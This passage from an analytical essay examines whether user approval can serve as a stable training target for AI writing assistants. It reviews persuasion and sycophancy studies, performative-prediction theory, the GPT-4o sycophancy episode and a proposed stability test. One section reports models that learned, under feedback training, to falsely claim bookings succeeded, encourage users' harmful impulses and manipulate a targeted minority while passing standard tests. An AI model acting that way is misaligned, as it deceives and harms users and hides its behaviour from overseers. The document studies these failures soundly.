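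*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of a similar assistant, suggests how this can happen. It reports that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The evidence is not strictly causal, but if the explanation is right, a writer who looks back over her text will find nothing she objects to, even if she would have written something quite different alone. The amount of help may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which longer, paragraph-level suggestions had more influence on writers' opinions.

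*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. Among the participants the researchers were later able to survey again, the AI had raised agreement by 12.9 points relative to the control chat, and human persuaders, some of them world champion debaters, had raised it by 7.3.

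Most of this had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants rated the proposals again, a median of ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

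For r(q), the fading matters more than the initial size of the effect, because the curve describes a user who has lived with a habit. One conversation with a remaining effect of 2 points would hardly change her lasting verdict. But a writing assistant is there every day, and these participants didn't keep talking to their persuader for ten months. In the short run, the conversations could reverse a verdict, which makes the circle troublesome. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of humans.

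Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed. This cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were false. So belief rises with the amount of argument over this range, but the rise doesn't show that people have learned anything true.

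Judgements can also drift without any argument. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and an image classifier trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. New participants then answered for each set, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their own. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before the interaction began. During the interaction, the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that set were "more sad" 56.3% of the time overall and 61.4% in the last block. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's showed no such drift.

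This is one pass through a loop from people to a machine and back to people. The researchers did not retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, so it is unclear whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. The drift can be called an error because the task had a correct answer, but there is no such answer for judging a user who gradually comes to approve of rewriting.

None of these four experiments measured considered approval of the AI. A new belief changes whether a user endorses the assistant rewriting her work only if her verdict depends on that belief. For example, she might come to endorse the rewriting if the assistant convinces her that readers prefer its sentences to hers.

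### Liking and reliance

Studies of *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to flatter their users or agree with them too readily, come closer because their participants judge the AI itself. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each had an eight-round conversation with an AI about a real conflict from their past. The AI affirmed the actions of some participants and not those of others. On 7-point scales, people with the affirming AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a companion experiment, 804 people read a single AI response to an invented conflict. The effects were larger there, at 2.04 points for being in the right and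 1.45 points for willingness to repair the conflict. In both experiments, participants gave their ratings right after the exchange.

Each participant rated only the AI they had met, so these ratings don't show that people approve of a behaviour more as they get used to it. r(q) compares verdicts on the same behaviour by people who are used to different amounts of it. If everyone preferred flattery, including people who had only ever had frank answers, the curve would be high and flat, and the experiments would have produced the same ratings. An assistant that followed those ratings would then flatter its users whatever it had done before.

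In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. People generally preferred to take such problems to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social life (5.51 against 5.70), although it spent no less time with other people. Both differences are small, each about a fifth of a standard deviation.

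Participants felt more understood by their AI over the weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier sessions. The feeling grew with both AIs, but faster with the sycophantic one than the neutral one. This is weak evidence that approval grows with exposure, since no other rating of the sessions rose. Mood after the conversations, for instance, stayed flat or declined slightly.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk briefly to all three AIs, without labels, and then pick one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Everyone judged the same options, as r(q) requires, but after the same brief experience of them, so the result is a single point on a curve. The researchers could have got several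 points by offering this choice to the groups from the three-week experiment after it ended.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants rated how much emotional support an AI provides before and after talking to one about their feelings for five minutes. The rating rose by 1.07 points, or 0.91 standard deviations, whether or not they had chosen to talk to an AI rather than a human. Their preferences about whom to confide in next also shifted. Part of this steep rise from no exposure to a little may be ordinary learning, because someone who has never confided in an AI can only guess what it is like. If so, ratings could soon level off with more exposure.

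### When a moderate amount works best

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, come closest to measuring a response curve. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. A strongly relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and took a personal interest in the user. The researchers made five versions, from very cold to very warm, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

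People liked the moderately warm version best and the warmest one less. Over the month, they rated the warm versions an average of 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. This advantage shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. If both trends had continued in a straight line, which nobody tested, the engagement ratings would have been equal a little over two weeks later. People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful.

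Participants came to like the AI less but want it more. They felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, especially with the warm versions, although most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. After the month, users of the warm versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than users of the cold ones, and the moderately warm version again had the strongest effect. In a parallel experiment with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

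The companionship question is the most useful for r(q) because everyone answered it, whichever version they had used. The answers show that repeated exposure changed people's attitude to the same thing. But that attitude is a desire, and people may disapprove of it on reflection, as a smoker may wish she didn't want to smoke.

If considered endorsement also peaked at a moderate amount, the designer's choice of revision rule would matter a great deal. Take the invented curve

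r(q) = 0.2 + 2q(1 − q).

The user would endorse rewriting for 20% of her drafts if the assistant never rewrites or always rewrites, and for 70% if it rewrites half of them. Starting from either extreme, the yes-or-no rule leads to comments only. Under the graded rule, the share of drafts rewritten, q, moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.52, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.67, and settles at about 0.65. A designer who tested only the two extremes would conclude that the user doesn't want her drafts rewritten, even though she would be content to have about two thirds of them rewritten.

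Of the studies described here, only this one provides any evidence of a falling curve, where people endorse a behaviour less as they are exposed to it more. The evidence is weak because each participant rated only one version, so those who had the warmest may have disliked that much warmth from the start.

### Approval now and regret later

In *Who's in Charge?*, the full paper on Anthropic's 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A user's actions might be distorted, for example, if she has Claude write her personal messages and sends them unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of the user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations during one week of December 2025.

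The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, which is a concern for any developer who trains models on such ratings. But the share was well below average in conversations with signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually departed from their own values.

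Those signs often included regret. In one group of about 50 cases from the December sample, users had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". The writing assistant's user makes a similar complaint in April, when her texts no longer sound like her.

The two sets of ratings come from different conversations, so they are not before-and-after measurements. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it there. The low ratings also partly result from how the conversations were grouped, since regret was one of the signs that put a conversation in that group. Even so, the pattern fits a user who approves of a message when she sends it and disowns it after seeing its effects.

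Asking users later doesn't always produce a better verdict. Users who had visibly adopted false beliefs gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, and most expressed no regret. Some acted on the beliefs by ending relationships or confronting people. If a designer had asked them again at the end of the conversation, most would have said it had gone well.

Sharma and colleagues say that a lost skill doesn't necessarily count against a system either. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. By this standard, the writing assistant user's difficulty starting a page matters if she writes to work out what she thinks, but perhaps not if she only writes routine reports.

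*Constructive Alignment* defines "reflective endorsement" as the degree to which a person still supports what has happened when she judges it by her preferences at a chosen time, T. The paper uses a single T for simplicity, but mentions that one could instead require endorsement throughout a period, or count later regret but give it less weight.

The response curve then needs a second variable for time, r(q, T). Suppose the assistant rewrites everything. After a week the user enjoys her free evenings and would endorse rewriting for 80% of her drafts, but after a year she would endorse it for only 30%. Under the yes-or-no rule, a designer who asks after a week keeps the assistant rewriting, and one who asks after a year switches it to comments. Kirk and colleagues argue that, at least for relationship-seeking, the short-term preferences developers typically use in training usually overestimate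 people's long-term approval, as they do in this example.

The designer also has to be careful about what she asks. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares people's stated reasons for wanting AI help with the choices they made. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a text required had the strongest relation (a correlation of about 0.6), yet they ranked it lower. The paper calls this a "preference inversion", which seems too strong, because the average ranks of urgency and effort were almost tied (2.06 and 2.18). The result still suggests asking the user for her verdict on an arrangement she has tried, rather than inferring it from what she says matters to her.

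### The missing experiment

To test an endorsement-based target directly, researchers would have to vary the amount of a behaviour, ask people whether they endorse it on reflection, adjust the system to their answers, and repeat. A short search found no study that does all of this.

| Study | What differed | What people's answers or actions showed | Did the system adapt to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
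| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinion of the assistant | Belief | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuader, and amount of argument | Belief, donations | No |
| Glickman and Sharot | Source of the answers shown | Perceptual judgement | Once, with new participants afterwards |
| Cheng and colleagues | Two styles | Belief, liking, intended reliance | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three styles | Liking, reliance | No |
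| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | Before and after five minutes | Belief about the AI, future choice | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Five strengths of one behaviour | Liking, wanting, reliance | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Nothing (observation only) | Liking, some regret | No |

Regret is the closest thing in the table to considered endorsement, but it comes only from users who happened to express it. The search found no deployed system for which the shape of r(q) is known.

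The published effect sizes can't fill this gap because none of the studies measures the behaviour and the verdict on the same scale. Under the graded rule, a smoothly rising curve leads to different outcomes from different starts only if its slope is above 1 somewhere, so that when the assistant rewrites ten more drafts in a hundred, the user comes to endorse rewriting for more than ten more. A smoothly falling curve produces lasting alternation only if its slope is -1 or steeper somewhere. A difference of 5.8 points between warm and cold versions of a chatbot can't be converted into a slope.

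Averages also don't show how close each person is to changing her mind. The small effects in the three-week study are therefore mildly reassuring about people with firm views, but much less so about people who are undecided.

The experiments with repeated use also lasted only three and four weeks, while the user in the running example changes over months, partly because she gets out of practice. None of the experiments in the table measured whether people had become worse at something they used to do themselves. A direct test would have to last long enough for that to happen and have enough participants to distinguish a slope just above 1 from one just below it.

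## Repeated retraining as a revision process

A company that trains its writing assistant on users' approval may already be running a revision sequence. It deploys a model that rewrites some share q of the drafts, trains the next model on users' verdicts, and repeats the process with that model, applying the revision rule once per round.

| Revision theory | Repeated retraining |
|---|---|
| Ground model | How users would respond to each possible model |
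| Hypothesis | What the deployed model assumes users endorse |
| Revision rule | Deploy, collect verdicts, retrain |
| Fixed point | A model that retraining returns unchanged |

Repeated retraining is an imperfect match for a revision process. The company sees only a sample of verdicts, so every round adds random error. It also tends to collect clicks, which reflect momentary liking better than considered approval.

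A company can train an assistant on approval without forming a loop. It can collect ratings once, train a model to predict them, and optimise the assistant against those predictions from then on, which ties the target to an earlier judgement. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot built this way. If the user endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the company collected his ratings, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he was bound to question them later.

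### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study this loop as *performative prediction*. In the standard example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Interpreting results about performative prediction as results about revision is new, but the mathematics carries over directly.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replace it with a *distribution map*, D(θ). Here θ stands for the numbers that define a model (not for a user's cognitive state, as it did earlier), and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once somebody deploys that model. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on example z. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on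 the data that its predecessor produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θₜ).

The map D stays the same throughout, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns it unchanged.

Three numbers determine whether retraining is sure to reach such a model:

- ε, the *sensitivity* of the data. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart. (The distance between distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting how much probability moves and how far.)
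- β, the *smoothness* of the loss, which limits how fast its gradient changes when the model or the data change.
- γ, the *strong convexity* of the loss, which is the least curvature it can have. A loss with positive γ is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to the same stable model from every starting model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

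The proof compares two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so at any candidate model the gradients of the two average losses differ by at most βεd. Since both losses curve by at least γ, their lowest points are at most βεd/γ apart. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

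Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions is missing. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The liar sentence alternates in the same way, and the curve is the same as for the traveller who forgets her passport when she is confident of remembering it. Real data can also jump like this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Among public school students in Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

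### The slope condition

To apply the theorem to the writing assistant, let y be 1 if the user would endorse rewriting a draft and 0 if she wouldn't, and let the loss be (y − q)². The average loss is smallest when q equals the average of y, which is r(q) for the previous q. Retraining with squared loss is therefore the graded rule. For this loss, β and γ are both 2, so γ/β = 1, and ε is the largest absolute slope of r. The graded rule therefore converges from every starting point if ε is below 1.

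The gentle falling curve r(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q meets this condition. After n rounds from q = 0, the distance to the fixed point is 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ, which first drops below 0.01 at n = 18, the number of rounds given earlier. The general formula of Perdomo and colleagues gives an upper bound of 20 rounds. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the factor approaches 1. With a slope of −0.95 and the same fixed point, getting within 0.01 would take 77 rounds.

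The yes-or-no rule also fits the scheme, with the loss (0.5 − y)q, which has no curvature. For a candidate share q′, the average loss is (0.5 − r(q))q′, which is lowest at q′ = 1 when r(q) exceeds 0.5 and at q′ = 0 when r(q) is below 0.5. Then γ = 0, so the theorem gives no guarantee however little the users respond. For example, if r(q) = 0.505 − 0.01q, the users' endorsement falls only from 50.5% to 49.5% as q rises from 0 to 1, yet the yes-or-no rule alternates between q = 0 and q = 1 forever. The graded rule comes within one percentage point of the fixed point in a single round.

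So the training objective matters as much as the user. Training resembles the graded rule if it estimates how often people approve of a behaviour and matches that share. Training that rewards whatever gets more approval pushes towards an extreme, like the yes-or-no rule, unless something else limits it.

The theorem requires a gentle slope everywhere, but a weaker condition is enough for q to return to a single fixed point after a small deviation. Each round multiplies the deviation by the slope of r at that point, so the deviation shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1. As q returns, it stays on one side of the fixed point if the slope is positive and alternates sides if it is negative.

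### Reaching a fixed point and choosing a good one

The S-shaped curve from the truth-teller-like case has a slope of 2 in the middle, which violates the theorem's condition. Retraining still settles, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it settles in the same place from every starting point.

A company that started at 0.30 on this curve would see q go to 0.17, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02 and then barely move. Its engineers would reasonably say that training had converged, but they would have no evidence that a start at 0.70 leads to 0.98. A categorical verdict has to hold from every start. The equivalent for a graded value is that all starts approach the same share, which happens when ε < γ/β. One smooth run isn't enough to establish this.

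A small update is even weaker evidence. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, practitioners stop retraining once the changes to the model fall below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, a company at q = 0.499 on the S-shaped curve would stop at once, because the next value is 0.498. But the fixed point at 0.5 repels nearby values, so further retraining would move q steadily away from it.

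The set of starting points that lead to a given fixed point is its *basin of attraction*. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), which deals with many actors adapting to one another, warns that early deployment choices can permanently determine which equilibrium a system reaches, even though developers make them when the consequences are hardest to predict. The assistant's first model is one of these choices. Its share of rewrites may reflect its training text or a product manager's taste, but it determines which users the company ends up with.

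Noise can also determine which basin the process ends up in. Suppose the assistant is at 0.49 on the S-shaped curve and the company estimates the next share from 100 verdicts. The true value is 0.48, but about three times in ten the estimate will be above 0.5, on the other side of the tipping point. Noise is less serious on the gentle falling curve, which has only one basin. With 100 verdicts a round, q would keep wandering around 0.5 with a typical deviation of 8 percentage points, and the company would need about 7,000 verdicts a round to reduce that to one point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that with enough data in each round, retraining very probably gets close to the stable model and stays there, but only when ε is below half of γ/β.

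Even a unique stable model need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it produces itself. A stable model need only have the lowest loss when every model is scored on the stable model's data. On the harmless curve r(q) = 0.7 + 0.1q, the stable share is 0.78 and the optimal one is 0.81. The optimal model rewrites more than the user endorses, which makes her approval slightly more common and so easier to predict. This lowers the loss by more than the model's own error raises it. Perdomo and colleagues also give a limit on the gap between the two models, which is small when people respond weakly and works out at 0.2 here.

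"Best" here refers only to the prediction score. On the S-shaped curve, 0.02 and 0.98 have equal loss, so even a company that found the optimum would learn nothing about which outcome is better for the user.

### Strong feedback

Most convergence results after 2020 still assumed that people respond only weakly to the model. Several papers from 2026 deal with stronger responses. One remedy is to mix in data that doesn't respond to the model. If such data makes up a share α of the total, the factor εβ/γ shrinks to (1 − α)εβ/γ, according to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026). The steep falling curve, on which the graded rule ends up swinging between 2% and 98%, has a maximum slope of size 2. A company could bring this below 1 and stop the swings by taking more than half of its verdicts from people who have never used the assistant. But the result would partly reflect those people's wishes.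 If they supply 60% of the verdicts and want a fifth of drafts rewritten, the assistant settles at rewriting about 40%, though at that share its actual users would endorse rewriting 69%.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He assumes that the outcome has two parts: a *stable signal* that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and the model's own prediction multiplied by a feedback coefficient b. If training also penalises large predictions with strength λ, retraining converges exactly when the absolute value of b is less than 1 + λ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for any b. The penalty changes the fixed point but preserves the ranking of the alternatives. Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on the display and 10% on quality, and he argues that repeated optimisation eventually settles on quality.

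Endorsement can take many rounds of retraining to settle. Let r(q) = 0.03 + 0.9q, so that nine tenths of the user's verdict depends on what she is used to. The fixed point is 0.3. An assistant that starts by rewriting everything needs 41 rounds to come within 0.01 of it, which takes more than ten years at three months a round.

The ranking also depends on feedback being equally strong for every alternative. Suppose the curve for reports is 0.2 + 0.5q and the one for emails is 0.1 + 0.8q. The part that doesn't depend on the assistant is larger for reports, but retraining settles at rewriting 40% of reports and 50% of emails. Hardt allows feedback to vary like this and notes that the stable point then need not align with the stable signal. The larger assumption is that some part of the user's approval is independent of the assistant. That part may be very small for a user who has forgotten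 what it was like to write alone.

Hardt's method for finding the fixed point early is useful when the response is close to linear. On the gentle falling curve, the first three values are 0, 0.9 and 0.18. The changes are 0.9 and −0.72, and their ratio gives the slope, −0.8. The fixed point is therefore 0.9/(1 + 0.8) = 0.5, which the company learns after two rounds instead of 18. On the S-shaped curve, the same calculation from q = 0 gives 0.02 but does not reveal the other fixed point at 0.98.

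He also lets people's responses change from round to round for outside reasons. If the feedback stays below the limit by a fixed margin, sequences from different starts still approach one another, even if none of them ever settles. This result holds when the rule changes, whereas the argument that a finite process must settle or cycle does not. It may be the more valuable property for an endorsement-based target, because the company's choice of a first model stops mattering.

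Without such a limit on feedback, even finding a stable model can be computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just past the threshold, the problem becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general games, even for squared loss and linear responses. Nobody knows a fast method for that. The result matters for models with many parameters, but not for a single share q, because one can find a fixed point of a continuous curve by repeatedly halving an interval.

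To avoid this difficulty, Farina and Perdomo have the company train each new model on all the data so far and, at the end, pick at random among all the models it has produced. They prove that this mixture becomes stable however people respond, provided that the training method does almost as well as any single fixed model would have done in hindsight. With the steep falling curve and a start at 0, the company gets 0.98, 0.02 and 0.98 if it uses only the latest verdicts, but 0.98, 0.50 and 0.50 if it uses all verdicts so far.

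A stable mixture is a weaker condition than a fixed point. No single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces, but a particular user may still get a model she dislikes. The theorem also does not imply that the stable mixture is unique. On the S-shaped curve, companies that start at 0.4 and 0.6 still move further apart.

### Models trained on simulated users

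The theorems describe loops that run for many rounds. In late 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran such a loop with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models. These users gave especially good conversations a thumbs-up and especially bad ones a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those labels and repeated the process until the users' satisfaction stopped rising.

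Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and they liked answers that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. A third model came to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

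In another experiment on the therapy chatbot, only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from details about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that looked only at average approval or average behaviour would hardly notice the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change either.

Corrections to the training data helped less than the researchers had expected. Mixing in safety examples had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but taught it to steer users away from booking.

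A plateau in satisfaction is roughly what a fixed point would look like in these runs, so they show that retraining can settle on something plainly bad. They are weaker evidence about whether retraining changes what users endorse, because the simulated users applied the same standards in every round and the model learned to exploit those standards without altering them. In the one exception, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher, so the model learned to leave out the risks. This is close to truth-teller-like endorsement, but Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, and cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues that found milder effects of this kind with human raters.

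### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, a similar problem affected real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

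OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

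This fits the difference between the two rules. OpenAI's training makes higher-rated responses more likely, so ratings that slightly favour agreement keep pushing the model toward it until another signal stops them. But this explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

The episode also didn't complete a revision sequence. Users' ratings shaped one new model, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, before training a successor on ratings of that model. The episode isn't clear evidence of liar-like endorsement either. People in the trial liked the model and the company withdrew it soon after the general release, but the trial involved a small number of users, and OpenAI's account doesn't show that any of them changed their minds.

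Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned, outside the measured feedback, that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company's other tests looked good and it decided to launch. Afterwards it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with approval that fades, though not with lasting approval that the model itself has produced. OpenAI also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials go well. It can base such a decision on its written description of how its models should behave, which already discouraged sycophancy and doesn't change with the latest ratings.

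## What testing a trained system for stability would require

To find out whether an endorsement-based target has definite content, a company would have to retrain the system from several starting points and compare the results, because one run shows only where one starting point leads. The test below is a proposal based on the revision rule, not an established method.

### The procedure

1. List the behaviours, including every way the system might influence the principal's opinion. Fix the defaults that turn a hypothesis into conduct.
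2. Decide what to ask people, after how much exposure, and what they should see before they answer.
3. Choose several starting hypotheses. These should at least include the product's current habits, "yes" to everything and "no" to everything.
4. For each hypothesis, set up a version of the system that acts on it, and check that it really does. An assistant with instructions to comment may still slip whole rewritten paragraphs into its comments.
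5. Let people live with that version, collect their considered verdicts, and use these as the next hypothesis. Stop when a complete hypothesis comes up for the second time, or after N rounds.
6. Put each behaviour in one of three classes. It is *settled* if the verdict ends up the same from every start. It is *start-dependent* if the verdict settles in at least one run, but not at the same value in all of them. It is *never settled* if the verdict keeps changing in every run.

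Logicians already sort sentences in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some sentences are unstable in every revision sequence, while others are stable in every sequence but true in some sequences and false in others.

Suppose the writing assistant can keep a copy of the user's original (K), rewrite her drafts (R) and offer unrequested ideas for the next paragraph (U). She always wants the copy and approves of rewriting only if the assistant already does it. She finds the ideas distracting when the assistant offers them but misses them when it stops. The digits stand for K, R and U in that order.

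| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 | 111 | 110 |

K is settled, R is start-dependent and U is never settled. The run from 111 can stop after two rounds, when 111 returns, and the run from 000 can stop after three.

### What to do with each class

It would be prudent for the assistant to act on a settled verdict without asking only where the user can easily undo the result. The user can easily undo keeping a copy, but not deleting the original. The assistant has the same reason to keep the copy whichever hypothesis it starts from, so a question would only take up the user's time. But the designer has tried only some of the starting hypotheses, and a system that steers its user in every run can reach the same verdict from all of them.

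Asking the user more questions about what she endorses can't settle a start-dependent behaviour, because she endorses whichever outcome she has. The company can instead apply a selection rule that it published before the test, such as going by her initial preferences. Publishing the rule early stops the company from choosing it after seeing which outcome sells better. But the rule is still the company's and not hers, and other reasonable rules can select different outcomes, so the company should at least tell her that it has made a choice on her behalf.

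If the principal's verdict on a behaviour never settles, the assistant can ask her what she wants and defer to the answer. A prediction of her verdict would soon be wrong, because acting on it changes the verdict, whereas her request is a fact. Frequent questions are a burden, though, and she may want the assistant to ask when it doesn't and to stop when it does, so the designer has to add asking to the list of behaviours to test. The assistant also needs a default for choices that can't wait for an answer, such as the tone it uses to ask which tone she prefers. The designer should first try a finer description of the behaviour or a fixed mix of behaviours, since either may make the question unnecessary.

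### How many people it takes

Suppose the designer wants to know one point of the response curve, such as r(0.5), to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If each participant gives a yes-or-no verdict on one draft, the required number is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2,

so 385 people. (The factor 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance when opinion is evenly split, which is the worst case.) Eleven points, from q = 0 to q = 1 in steps of 0.1, take 4,235 people if each of them lives with only one version of the assistant.

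Even this may not be enough. Each estimate has a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.05, so the chance that all eleven are within 0.05 is only 0.95¹¹, or 57%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 800 people per point, or nearly 9,000 in all.

Under the graded rule, a rising curve can lead to different outcomes only if its slope exceeds 1 somewhere, and slopes are harder to measure than points. With 385 people per point, the slope between two neighbouring points has a margin of error of about 0.7, so a measured slope of 1 is compatible with true slopes from 0.3 to 1.7. Reducing the margin to 0.2 takes about 4,800 people per point.

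The yes-or-no rule takes fewer people to test because the designer only needs to know which side of the threshold a point is on. If the true value is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, a hundred people are plenty. If the true value is 0.52, it takes about 2,400 people to reduce the margin of error to the 0.02 gap. It makes sense to start with small groups and add people only where the result is close to the threshold.

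Comparing separate groups of users can't show how many individuals' verdicts depend on the assistant, however large the groups are. Suppose 70% of people endorse rewriting, both among those whose assistant only comments and among those whose assistant always rewrites. Perhaps the same 70% would endorse it in either case and 30% never would. But the figures would be the same if 40% always endorsed it, 30% endorsed it only while their assistant was rewriting, and 30% only while it wasn't. In that case, the verdicts of 60% of users would depend on the assistant. The data can't distinguish these two populations, because each person has used only one version. Giving some people both versions in random order would help, provided that the effects of the first wear off before the second begins.

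### How long it takes

If a user needs three months to adjust, five rounds take fifteen months. Companies replace their models within months, so the model being tested would probably be out of use by the end.

The designer can save most of this time by having eleven groups each live with a different version of the assistant during the same three months. She can then draw a curve through the results and calculate any number of revision rounds from any starting point. This works because the revision rule always gives the same output for the same hypothesis. It fails if people's verdicts also depend on their earlier habits, so one more group should go through several rounds in sequence as a check.

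The results may also apply to later models, because the hypotheses concern habits such as "rewrites everything" rather than a particular model. But if the next model writes much better, users may mind its rewriting less, and the old curve would no longer apply. For each new model, a company could remeasure three points on the curve with 1,155 people and repeat the full test only if those points have moved.

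### Choosing among a million hypotheses

Measuring the whole rule becomes impractical when there are many behaviours. Twenty yes-or-no behaviours make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, hypotheses, and a separate group of 385 people for each would require about 404 million participants. The designer therefore has to leave out nearly all of the hypotheses.

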